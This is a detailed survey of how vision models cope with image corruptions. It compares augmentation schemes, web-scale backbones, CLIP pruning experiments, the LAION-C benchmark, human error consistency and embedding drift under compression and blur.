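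DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), distorts training pictures with another neural network. It passes each picture through a network built to compress images or increase their resolution, while randomly changing that network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The resulting pictures show the same objects with odd textures, colours or smears, and the classifier trains on them along with the originals.

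Both schemes improved ResNet-50 considerably without adding any new photographs:

| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | mCE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 |
| Both | 53.6 |

These gains are several years old, but they show that a developer can lower mCE by 23 points without web-scale data. It is less clear whether such a network is robust to corruption in general.

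### Corruptions unlike the training distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. To measure how similar two distortions are, they ran pictures through a trained network before and after each distortion and described the distortion by the average change in the network's internal features. To compare an augmentation scheme with a corruption, they sampled many distortions from the scheme and measured the distance from the corruption to the closest one. They used the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from distortions it sees only occasionally.

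The shorter this distance, the better the trained network tended to do on the corruption. AugMix leaves out the exact operations used in ImageNet-C, but a blend of other operations can still come close to one of the test's corruptions, so the test may not be new to the network.

They then built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several of the recent augmentation schemes did much worse on it than their ImageNet-C scores suggested. Augmentation had made networks robust mainly to distortions similar to those in training. Azulay and Weiss had found much the same when they trained a network on shifted pictures.

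Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) report results for each corruption in this set in *Later Is Better*, a study of how to speed up vision transformers by merging similar patches inside the network. They tested two small models, DeiT-S and ViT-S, with about a quarter of the computation removed. The table gives accuracy at the highest corruption strength, on 5,000 pictures per corruption, with their preferred merging schedule.

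| ImageNet-C-bar corruption | DeiT-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 70.2% | 66.9% |
| Sparkles | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Plasma noise | 52.9% | 36.1% |
| Sine waves | 31.7% | 26.4% |
| Single-frequency greyscale | 30.7% | 34.0% |
| Inverse sparkles | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Mean of all ten | 50.9% | 48.7% |

With a more conventional merging schedule, accuracy on inverse sparkles was 18.7% for DeiT-S and 18.0% for ViT-S. Merging probably explains little of these low scores, since with the preferred schedule it reduced DeiT-S's performance on ImageNet-C by only 0.24 points on average.

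ImageNet-C-bar is no harder than ImageNet-C on average. At the highest strength, the same DeiT-S gets 39.2% on ImageNet-C, almost 12 points less than on ImageNet-C-bar. But accuracy varies widely from one corruption to another. Both models handle sparkles well and fail on inverse sparkles, and on plasma noise two models of similar size differ by 17 points. Accuracy also varies within ImageNet-C, where ViT-S gets 70.2% on changed brightness and 16.3% on changed contrast. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle an untested corruption.

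Cha and colleagues did not vary the augmentation used in training, so their study does not repeat Mintun, Kirillov and Xie's experiment. They also tested only two small models on this set, so we can't tell from their results how a web-scale backbone would do on inverse sparkles.

### Web-scale backbones

ImageNet-C may be an easier test for web-scale backbones because the web already contains many blurred and compressed pictures. The largest recent comparison of such models on ImageNet-C is in the DINOv3 paper of August 2025. Siméoni and colleagues froze each backbone, trained a linear probe on the ordinary ImageNet training pictures and tested it on several other datasets. The ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better.

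| Model | Pretrained on | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images alone | 7 billion | 88.4% | 91.1% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | images and text | 1.9 billion | 89.3% | 92.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 1.1 billion | 87.3% | 81.1% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 1 billion | 89.1% | 92.2% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | images alone | 7 billion | 85.9% | 75.6% | 31.2 |
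| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 18 billion | 87.9% | 85.2% | 33.0 |
| ViT-22B | labelled images | 22 billion | 89.5% | 94.3% | not reported |

Perception Encoder is a contrastive image-text model from Meta, and ViT-22B is a very large Google model trained on billions of labelled images. Siméoni and colleagues say that DINOv3 is the most robust to corruptions, and it does have the best result among the models with a score on this benchmark. ViT-22B has no score on it, and its other figures come from an earlier paper that used a slightly different procedure, so the comparison doesn't show whether DINOv3 is more robust than ViT-22B.

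The difference between DINOv3's 19.6 and ResNet-50's 76.7 does not isolate the effect of web-scale training. The test pipelines differed, and Siméoni and colleagues gave each self-supervised or image-text model images large enough to make 1,024 patches, four times as many as a 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches. A developer who runs the same backbone on smaller images to reduce computation may get a different score.

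Neither the number of training images nor the number of parameters explains the order in the table. DINOv2 trained on far fewer images than SigLIP 2 but has a lower corruption error. EVA-CLIP has about 16 times as many parameters as DINOv2 but a higher error. Web-DINO is the most useful comparison for DINOv3, because both are self-supervised models with 7 billion parameters. Web-DINO trained on uncurated web images, and its error is 31.2, compared with 19.6 for DINOv3. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain DINOv3's score. The two models also differ in training method, so the gap can't be attributed to data selection alone.

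Franca has the same size and patch design as DINOv2 and also learns from images alone, but its developers trained it on public datasets. Its corruption error is 40.0, compared with 24.1 for DINOv2. The two models differ by only 2.5 points in accuracy on clean images, which can't explain most of the gap in corruption error.

Robustness to new kinds of picture doesn't explain the order either. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 have the same accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, and differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet Sketch, but SigLIP 2's corruption error is about a third higher. A developer who compared the two models only on sketches and artworks would miss this difference. The result fits Taori and colleagues' finding that effective robustness to new photographs was only weakly related to effective robustness to artificial corruption.

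Augmentation may partly explain the good scores of DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINOv2's published training code randomly changes the colours of the crops and blurs some of them, whereas CLIP's original training used only random crops. The student and teacher networks have to agree despite these changes, much as AugMix trains a network to give consistent outputs for altered versions of a picture. Some of the apparent benefit of web-scale training may therefore come from heavy augmentation. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Web-DINO and Franca build on similar methods and score much worse.

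### Supervised models against CLIP

Every self-supervised and image-text model in the DINOv3 table gets the same kind of exposure to ImageNet's labels, through the linear probe. Comparisons between supervised models and zero-shot CLIP lack this control. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024; first released in 2023) compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, using one model of each design trained with labels and one trained in the CLIP manner.

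All four models have 87 to 89 million parameters. The supervised models trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million pictures, and then on the usual ImageNet training set. The CLIP models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION and were not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The supervised models did better on most of the robustness sets, including ImageNet-C, and the CLIP models were ahead only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. But the supervised models were also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, at 85.5% compared with 67.0% and 66.3% for the CLIP models. Vishniakov and colleagues think fine-tuning probably explains the supervised models' advantage, because all the robustness sets use ImageNet's classes. That seems right, since a model that starts more than 18 points ahead can lose much more accuracy under corruption and still score higher.

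The same study finds an advantage for CLIP when it measures errors differently. ImageNet-X labels ImageNet pictures with factors that make them difficult, such as unusual texture, darkness or an object blocking the view. For each factor, one can calculate

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with the factor) / (1 − accuracy overall).

CLIP's ratios are lower, but its overall error rate is 33%, compared with 14.5% for the supervised models. If each model got 40% of the dark pictures wrong, CLIP's ratio would be about 1.2 and the supervised model's about 2.8, even though a user would see the same number of errors from both. Developers can use the ratio to find which pictures are unusually difficult for a given model, but not to choose a model for dark pictures.

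### Graded shifts

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tried to measure how models fail as a change gets gradually stronger. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. For each class and each change, they trained a small add-on to the generator whose effect they could increase in steps. The first quarter of the generation process fixes the picture's rough layout, so they switched the add-on on only after that, to mostly preserve the object's shape. The 14 changes are eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and six weather conditions, such as heavy snow and fog. These are quite different from the pixel-level damage in ImageNet-C.

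| Model | No change | Level 2.0 | Level 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 93% | 86% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 80% | 72% |

At the strongest level, CLIP has lost about 5 points and ConvNeXt-L about 12 (13 if calculated from the rounded accuracies). ConvNeXt-L is more accurate than CLIP up to level 2.0 and slightly less accurate at level 2.5, so the better choice depends on how often strong changes occur in use. DINOv2 loses about 6 points but is more accurate than CLIP at every level shown.

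The summary scores rank CLIP ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt-L in opposite orders for the same reason. Averaged over the changes and relative to AlexNet, CLIP has a corruption error of 0.445 and ConvNeXt-L has 0.354, so ConvNeXt-L makes fewer errors. With clean errors subtracted, CLIP scores 0.228 and ConvNeXt-L scores 0.672, so CLIP loses less accuracy. A paper that reported only one of the two scores could make either model look more robust, depending on which score it chose.

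CLIP was trained on web images and captions, while this ConvNeXt-L was trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. The two models also have different designs, and CLIP's image encoder is about one and a half times as large.

The test's filter for bad pictures may also favour CLIP and DINOv2. A generator sometimes changes a picture so much that it no longer shows the intended object. Dünkel and colleagues removed such pictures partly by checking whether their CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings still resembled those of the unchanged picture. A picture that confuses both models is more likely to fail this check, even if a person would still recognise the object. Dünkel and colleagues' tests suggest the problem is limited. Their combined filter wrongly removed 12% of the valid pictures in a hand-labelled set, compared with 36% for a filter based on CLIP alone. They did not report whether the wrongly removed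 pictures were especially difficult for CLIP or DINOv2.

We can see the effect of ImageNet labels by comparing CLIP models with the same encoder design and pretraining. The ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 has a corruption error of 0.420 on CNS-Bench. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet reduces this by about a third, to 0.282, but raises its relative error from 0.230 to 0.482. The fine-tuned model is more accurate on changed pictures, but it loses more accuracy when a picture changes. The same pattern appears in the CLIP paper, which used sketches rather than generated snow and cartoons.

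### Keeping size, data and labels fixed

Cha and colleagues also tested several larger models on ImageNet-C. All of them had been trained on ImageNet's labels by the end of training, so CLIP no longer had the disadvantage of never having seen the labels. The figures are average accuracy at the highest corruption strength, again with about a quarter of the computation removed.

| Earlier training | Base size | Large size |
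|---|---|---|
| Supervised, AugReg recipe | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| CLIP, 400 million image-text pairs | 45.1% | 58.4% |
| MAE, ImageNet pictures without labels | 44.1% | 54.2% |

MAE is a self-supervised method that trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. At base size, CLIP is only 1 point ahead of MAE, despite pretraining on about 300 times as many pictures. At large size, it is 4.2 points ahead. The supervised models do better than both. Their training recipe, AugReg, relies on strong augmentation and other measures against overfitting. DeiT-B, another supervised model of base size, gets 45.9%, so labels alone don't explain AugReg's result.

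This is fairly direct evidence that a large web dataset does not by itself make a fine-tuned model robust to ImageNet-C. It applies less well to CLIP without fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can remove some of CLIP's robustness. The models' fine-tuning recipes and clean accuracy may also differ.

The comparisons so far control for quite different things:

| Comparison | Model size | Pretraining images | Training on ImageNet labels |
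|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, Siméoni and colleagues | differs | differ | same |
| DINOv3 and Web-DINO, Siméoni and colleagues | same | differ | same |
| Supervised and CLIP, Vishniakov and colleagues | same | differ | differs |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt-L, Dünkel and colleagues | differs | differ | differs |
| CLIP before and after fine-tuning, Dünkel and colleagues | same | same | differs |
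| CLIP and MAE at base size, Cha and colleagues | same | differ | same |
| ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet, Dünkel and colleagues | same | same | same |

None of these comparisons changes only the number of web images. The last one uses no web-scale data, but it shows how much the training method can reduce error when model size, images and labels stay the same. An ordinary supervised ViT-B/16 has a relative error of 0.926 on CNS-Bench. Self-supervised training on the same images before fine-tuning lowers the error to between about 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the method. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many images, gives 0.722. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining helps more than additional labelled data, though MAE, at 0.732, only about matches the ImageNet-21K result.

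Dünkel and colleagues also looked at whether larger models are more robust. Within the DeiT3 family of supervised transformers, the relative error falls from 0.747 for the small model to 0.582 for the huge one. But larger models are also more accurate on unchanged pictures, and controlling for this left no benefit from the additional parameters.

The base-size DeiT3 model has the same basic design as the ordinary ViT-B/16 and was also trained only on ImageNet's images and labels. Its relative error is 0.610, lower than any of the self-supervised models in the comparison. Its training recipe includes random blur, greyscale and solarisation, which inverts the brighter pixels. Dünkel and colleagues did not test these ingredients separately, but a newer recipe reduced the relative error by about a third without additional images.

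## Distortions the web rarely contains: the LAION-C test

A good score on ImageNet-C may only show that a model has seen similar corruptions before. When the benchmark appeared in 2019, most classifiers had trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so its noise and blur were new to them. Models trained on web pictures may already have seen both. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures that looked like the test images. For a model trained on such pictures, a good ImageNet-C score may be weak evidence of how well it handles distortions it has never seen.

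This objection matters when nobody can list in advance how the images might be distorted. If a camera only ever produces mild blur, its owner needs a model that handles mild blur, regardless of why the model can handle it.

Exposure to a distortion during training also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle it well. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 averages 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C at the middle of the five corruption strengths, but gets only 51.8% on zoom blur and 42.4% on frosted-glass blur.

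### Retraining CLIP without sketches

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove the relevant pictures from the training data and retrain. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* for several of the natural shifts on which CLIP had looked robust, including sketches and artworks. They measured how similar two pictures were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% on sketches with a near-copy there.

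That correlation could have another cause, since an odd sketch may be both rare on the web and hard to recognise. So they removed pictures and retrained. For each test picture t, they found its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set,

s*(t) = max s(t, x) over all x in ImageNet,

and then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to t than s*(t). After this pruning, the web collection contained nothing closer to the test pictures than ImageNet did. They started with about 200 million LAION pictures, left after removing near-duplicates, added ImageNet's training set, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on each version.

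Pruning for ImageNet Sketch removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the collection, and accuracy on that test fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million, and accuracy there fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Both drops are small. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the sketch-pruned CLIP would be expected to get only about 14% on ImageNet Sketch, some 30 points less. The paper concludes that close matches are not the main reason for CLIP's good results.

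However, the pruning removed only the closest matches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the pruning might delete similar dog sketches but leave millions of sketches of other things. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and says that removing a whole style would require a reliable way to recognise it.

A year later, much the same group built LAION-Natural, a set of about 57 million natural images, described in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the threshold high enough that 98% of the held-out pictures classified as natural really were. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 pruning were still renditions.

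They then trained CLIP models on sets of equal size and tested the models on the usual test sets, with pictures of the wrong style removed.

| Training set, about 57 million pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

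Trained without renditions, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million and 57 million training images, so there is no sign that more natural images would close the gap. The paper says web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains.

On this reading, CLIP needs to have seen sketches, but not sketches of the same thing, and the two studies fit together fairly well, even though the later one is presented as a challenge to the earlier. The word "illusion" still seems too strong. In 2024 Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so models do learn something from photographs that carries over. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about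 the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples.

These experiments concern style, and the authors only expect that other kinds of change would give the same result. Repeating the experiments for image corruptions would be hard because almost every photograph on the web has been JPEG-compressed at some point, so no large web collection is free of that corruption. Li and colleagues instead left the training data alone and built a test, LAION-C, from distortions that are rare in web images.

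### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C starts from 4,368 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and tool. Li and colleagues applied six distortions to each picture at five strengths, which gives 131,040 test images. Random guessing would get 6.25% of them right.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with part of another picture that has a similar average colour |
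| Glitched | slides random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short line segments in the local average colour |
| Geometric Shapes | covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars |
| Stickers | covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures |
| Luminance Checkerboard | changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern |

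At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those of ImageNet-C. One is a distance between collections of images called FID. It treats the embeddings of each collection as a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance Σ (a description of how the cloud spreads in each direction), and computes

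FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)<sup>1/2</sup>),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The embeddings came from a CLIP-trained ViT-B, which makes the figure harder to interpret. Such an encoder may have learned to place a blurred dog close to a sharp one, so a small distance for blurred pictures could reflect the encoder's tolerance of blur rather than how common blur is in LAION. The distance probably also grows with the severity of the distortion, and LAION-C's distortions are severe.

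The LAION-C paper also points out that models do worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to the models, because familiar distortions can also be hard. The argument also becomes circular if one then uses the unfamiliarity to explain the low scores.

How the distortions are made is more convincing than either measurement, because hardly anyone uploads photographs redrawn as bent vertical lines. Still, it is safer to call the distortions rare than absent, since photomosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and Li and colleagues based their Glitched distortion on a public program that produces glitch effects.

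The researchers also chose LAION-C's distortions for difficulty. They started with a larger pool, found that current models handled the simpler distortions well, and kept challenging ones. LAION-C therefore probably makes models look worse than a randomly chosen unfamiliar distortion would.

### Scores by model

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. The table shows some of them, with accuracy on LAION-C averaged over all distortions and strengths.

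| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 30 million images, partly hidden | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02, large | 38 million images, partly hidden | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP | 2 billion image-text pairs | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP | 2 billion image-text pairs | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| ViT-B/16, AugReg | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 85.5% | 47.1% |
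| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 2 billion image-text pairs | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | none before ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |

Model scores differ far more on LAION-C than on ImageNet. ResNet-50 scores about 4 points lower than the AugReg ViT-B/16 on clean images and 27 points lower on distorted ones.

The number of web images explains little of the models' ranking. The ViT-H has more parameters than the ViT-L, was trained on five times as many pairs and receives larger images, yet it scores half a point lower. The two base-size transformers are nearly equal on ImageNet, but the one pretrained on about 14 million labelled pictures beats the CLIP model pretrained on 2 billion web pairs by almost 11 points, and by 26 on Glitched pictures. The CLIP model's larger patches may explain part of the gap, but AugReg's supervised models also beat CLIP models in Cha and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C.

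EVA, the best model, was trained on 30 million images, fewer than any of the CLIP models. It learned by predicting a CLIP model's features for hidden parts of an image. Because that CLIP model was trained on web-scale data, EVA's score can't be credited to those 30 million images alone.

Size seems to help more. Among the models pretrained on 2 billion pairs, accuracy rises from 36.4% for the ViT-B to 57.3% for the ViT-H, and from 42.3% for a base-size ConvNeXt to 54.8% for the XXL version. The models in each comparison also differ in patch size, image size and fine-tuning.

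All the models in the table had trained on ImageNet labels, so zero-shot CLIP might lose less accuracy under these distortions than the fine-tuned CLIP encoders did.

Despite the exposure objection, ImageNet-C scores still predict how models rank on LAION-C fairly well. Li and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.66 between the two benchmarks across 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ties aside, a value of 0.66 means that the model with the higher ImageNet-C score also scores higher on LAION-C in about 83% of pairs.

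Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept pictures and text and answer in text. On a subset of 48,000 images, GPT-4o got 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 50.2%, below the best specialised vision models. When asked to explain their answers, they often cited the small inserted pictures. GPT-4o, for example, labelled a mosaic of a fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies. Much newer models have since replaced both, and there seem to be no published LAION-C scores for these successors, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

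### What fine-tuning recovers

Low scores could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied, then tested it again.

| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
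| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None (16 classes) | 99.8% | 99.2% |

So the distorted images keep most of the information needed to identify the objects. The clearest case is Vertical Lines at the highest strength, where training on that exact distortion raises accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%. Before that training, the model could not use the information, despite having been pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs from the web. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that sufficiently varied data produces robustness to distortions in general.

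The gain from fine-tuning doesn't show how well the model would handle other unfamiliar distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that augmentation helps mainly with corruptions like those in training. Li and colleagues don't recommend this kind of fine-tuning as a route to robustness, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on features people would not use.

The paper also gives accuracy at each strength, and the averages match the table for four of the distortions but not for Geometric Shapes and Stickers. Before fine-tuning, the figures by strength average about 12% for Geometric Shapes (the table has 64.4%) and about 45% for Stickers (the table has 24.6%). Using these averages would lower the ViT-H's overall LAION-C score from 57.3% to about 52%. After fine-tuning, Stickers averages 61% instead of 67.4%. The paper does not explain the differences, so I would put little weight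 on any single model's score for these two distortions.

### People against models

To find out how people cope with the distortions, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened cabin. Each student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each completed ten blocks of 60 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials across all students. The warm-up used other distortions, so the students had no practice on the ones in the test.

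| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA, giant | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% |

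A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best networks on distorted pictures. Li and colleagues call the new result reassuring. They argue that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, not just distortions they have seen in training.

EVA gets 97.2% on brightness checkerboards, though it can hardly have seen many in training. The best models can therefore handle some distortions that the web rarely contains, so exposure doesn't fully explain their performance. But the base-size CLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs gets only 54.0% on the same pictures, about the same as the average person. Some web-trained models generalise well to this distortion and others don't, so the training data alone can't be the reason.

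The overall comparison with people depends heavily on the choice of distortions. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, EVA averages 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best people and 55.1% for the average person. Its overall lead over the best people comes entirely from the other three distortions.

The results also depend on the strength of the distortions. Li and colleagues adjusted each distortion until either people or a ViT-B fell to chance at the top level. This is standard practice in perception experiments and makes differences easy to see, but an accuracy of 55% or 67% has no meaning outside the test. The fourth level of Stickers, for example, isn't matched to the damage that a dirty lens or a failing sensor would cause.

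The "best person" is also a composite, because the 55.2% averages the top scores of different people. Each student apparently worked on two of the six distortions, completing five blocks of each, so about six people saw any one distortion. When the paper compares the best person with the best model on each distortion, it compares the best of about six people with the best of dozens of models, which favours the models. This can't explain a gap of 34 points on checkerboards, but it could matter for Vertical Lines, where the two scores are close.

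Li and colleagues think that when shapes or stickers cover nine tenths of an object, models probably beat people by using what remains of the background. Water, for instance, suggests a boat. The answer is often right, but such a model might also report a boat when the picture shows only water. For the checkerboards, they suggest that transformers have an advantage because their attention mechanism processes light and dark regions separately. That can't be the full explanation, since ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional model, scores 77.4% and also beats the best person.

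### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Two observers with equal accuracy can fail on quite different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide. If p<sub>obs</sub> is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and p<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected from independent observers with the same accuracies, then

κ = (p<sub>obs</sub> − p<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>exp</sub>).

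A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a person gets 50 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 70 right. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% of the pictures. If they are actually both right on 42 pictures and both wrong on 22, they agree on 64%, so κ = (0.64 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.28.

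Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as the share of pictures on which the model would have to copy the person's success or failure, if it answered independently on the rest. This holds when the person is right half the time, and in the example the share is 28%. They also show that a low κ can partly reflect a difference in accuracy. If the model gets right everything that the person gets right, plus 20 more pictures, the two agree on 80% but κ is only 0.6.

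On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranges from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the main text gives 0 to 0.4). Older models had κ values in a similar range on other distorted pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

Even these values may overstate the agreement. The paper's description suggests that κ was calculated over pictures of all distortion strengths together, in which case shared difficulty alone could produce values as high as those on LAION-C. For example, if a person and a model each get 90% of easy pictures and 10% of hard ones right, and their errors within each group are unrelated, they agree on 82% of an equal mix of the two, and κ is 0.64.

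The experiment collected only one person's answer for each distorted picture, so nobody can calculate how well two people would agree. A κ of 0.4 might therefore be low or close to the achievable maximum.

An older collection of distorted pictures, *modelvshuman*, does have several people's answers for each picture. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the collection's 65 distortion conditions by how much they reduced human accuracy. In 11 of them, people did not score reliably above chance, and their errors agreed much less with one another. Such conditions are little help in judging whether models resemble people, and the highest strengths of LAION-C may have the same problem. In easier conditions, two people's errors generally agreed more than a person's and a model's. Vision-language models, the group that includes CLIP, most consistently came closest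 to people.

When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to results from the same collection, the gap between people and models appeared to be real, but many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically significant. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, so rankings of models by how human their errors look are unreliable. Accuracy cannot replace κ in these rankings, because *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that, for silhouettes, a more accurate model does not always agree more with people's usual answers.

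Low agreement helps when a person and a model check the same pictures, because they catch more errors if they fail on different ones. But it is a problem for someone who supervises a model by eye, judging which pictures are too degraded to trust. On LAION-C, the pictures that people find hard are only a rough guide to those the model gets wrong.

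## Compression, blur and brightness: how far embeddings move and what tasks lose

LAION-C's distortions are rare and severe by design. Most images that reach an encoder in ordinary use have undergone milder changes, such as compression by a website, brightening by a phone, or slight blur from an out-of-focus lens. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six web-scale encoders on nine such changes. They first measured how far each change moves the embedding, which requires no labels or particular task, and then how much accuracy is lost in tasks built on the embeddings.

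Four of the encoders are OpenAI's CLIP models and two are Meta's DINOv2 models. All nine types of change also appear in ImageNet-C, but several are milder here. For example, JPEG quality ranges from 70 down to 30, while the mildest setting in ImageNet-C's published code is 25.

### The smallest enclosing ball

These encoders' embeddings are usually scaled to length 1, so each one is a point on a sphere of radius 1. If someone compresses a picture at several qualities and embeds every version, the result is a small cluster of points. Liu and colleagues measure the cluster by the radius of the smallest ball that contains it, which they call DivergenceRadius:

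r(x) = min<sub>c</sub> max<sub>k</sub> ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖.

Here x is the picture, P(x, k) is the picture altered at strength k, f is the encoder and c is the centre of the ball, which can lie anywhere. The original picture counts as one of the versions. If no change moves the embedding, r is 0.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and all the points lay on the unit circle. The original picture is at 0°, a lightly compressed version at 5° and a heavily compressed one at 12°. The smallest ball containing all three is centred halfway along the straight line between the points at 0° and 12°. Its radius is half the length of that line, which is sin 6°, or about 0.10. The point at 5° is inside the ball, so it doesn't affect the radius. The radius therefore depends on the most extreme versions, much as worst-shift robustness does.

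When two versions determine the ball's size in this way, their cosine similarity is 1 − 2r², so a radius r of 0.10 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.98.

Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, based on the cosine similarity of the two most distant versions. They prefer the ball because of an extreme case. If three versions of a picture land at 0°, 120° and 240°, their embeddings cancel out and nothing stable is left. The ball then has radius 1, the maximum, but the simpler measure is only 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, and both measures led to the same conclusions.

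The radius can only grow as more strengths are added, so two radii are comparable only if they cover the same range of strengths. Liu and colleagues used five evenly spaced strengths per change. In their trial with JPEG compression, adding more hardly increased the radius, but it took about 20 randomly chosen strengths to reach a similar radius.

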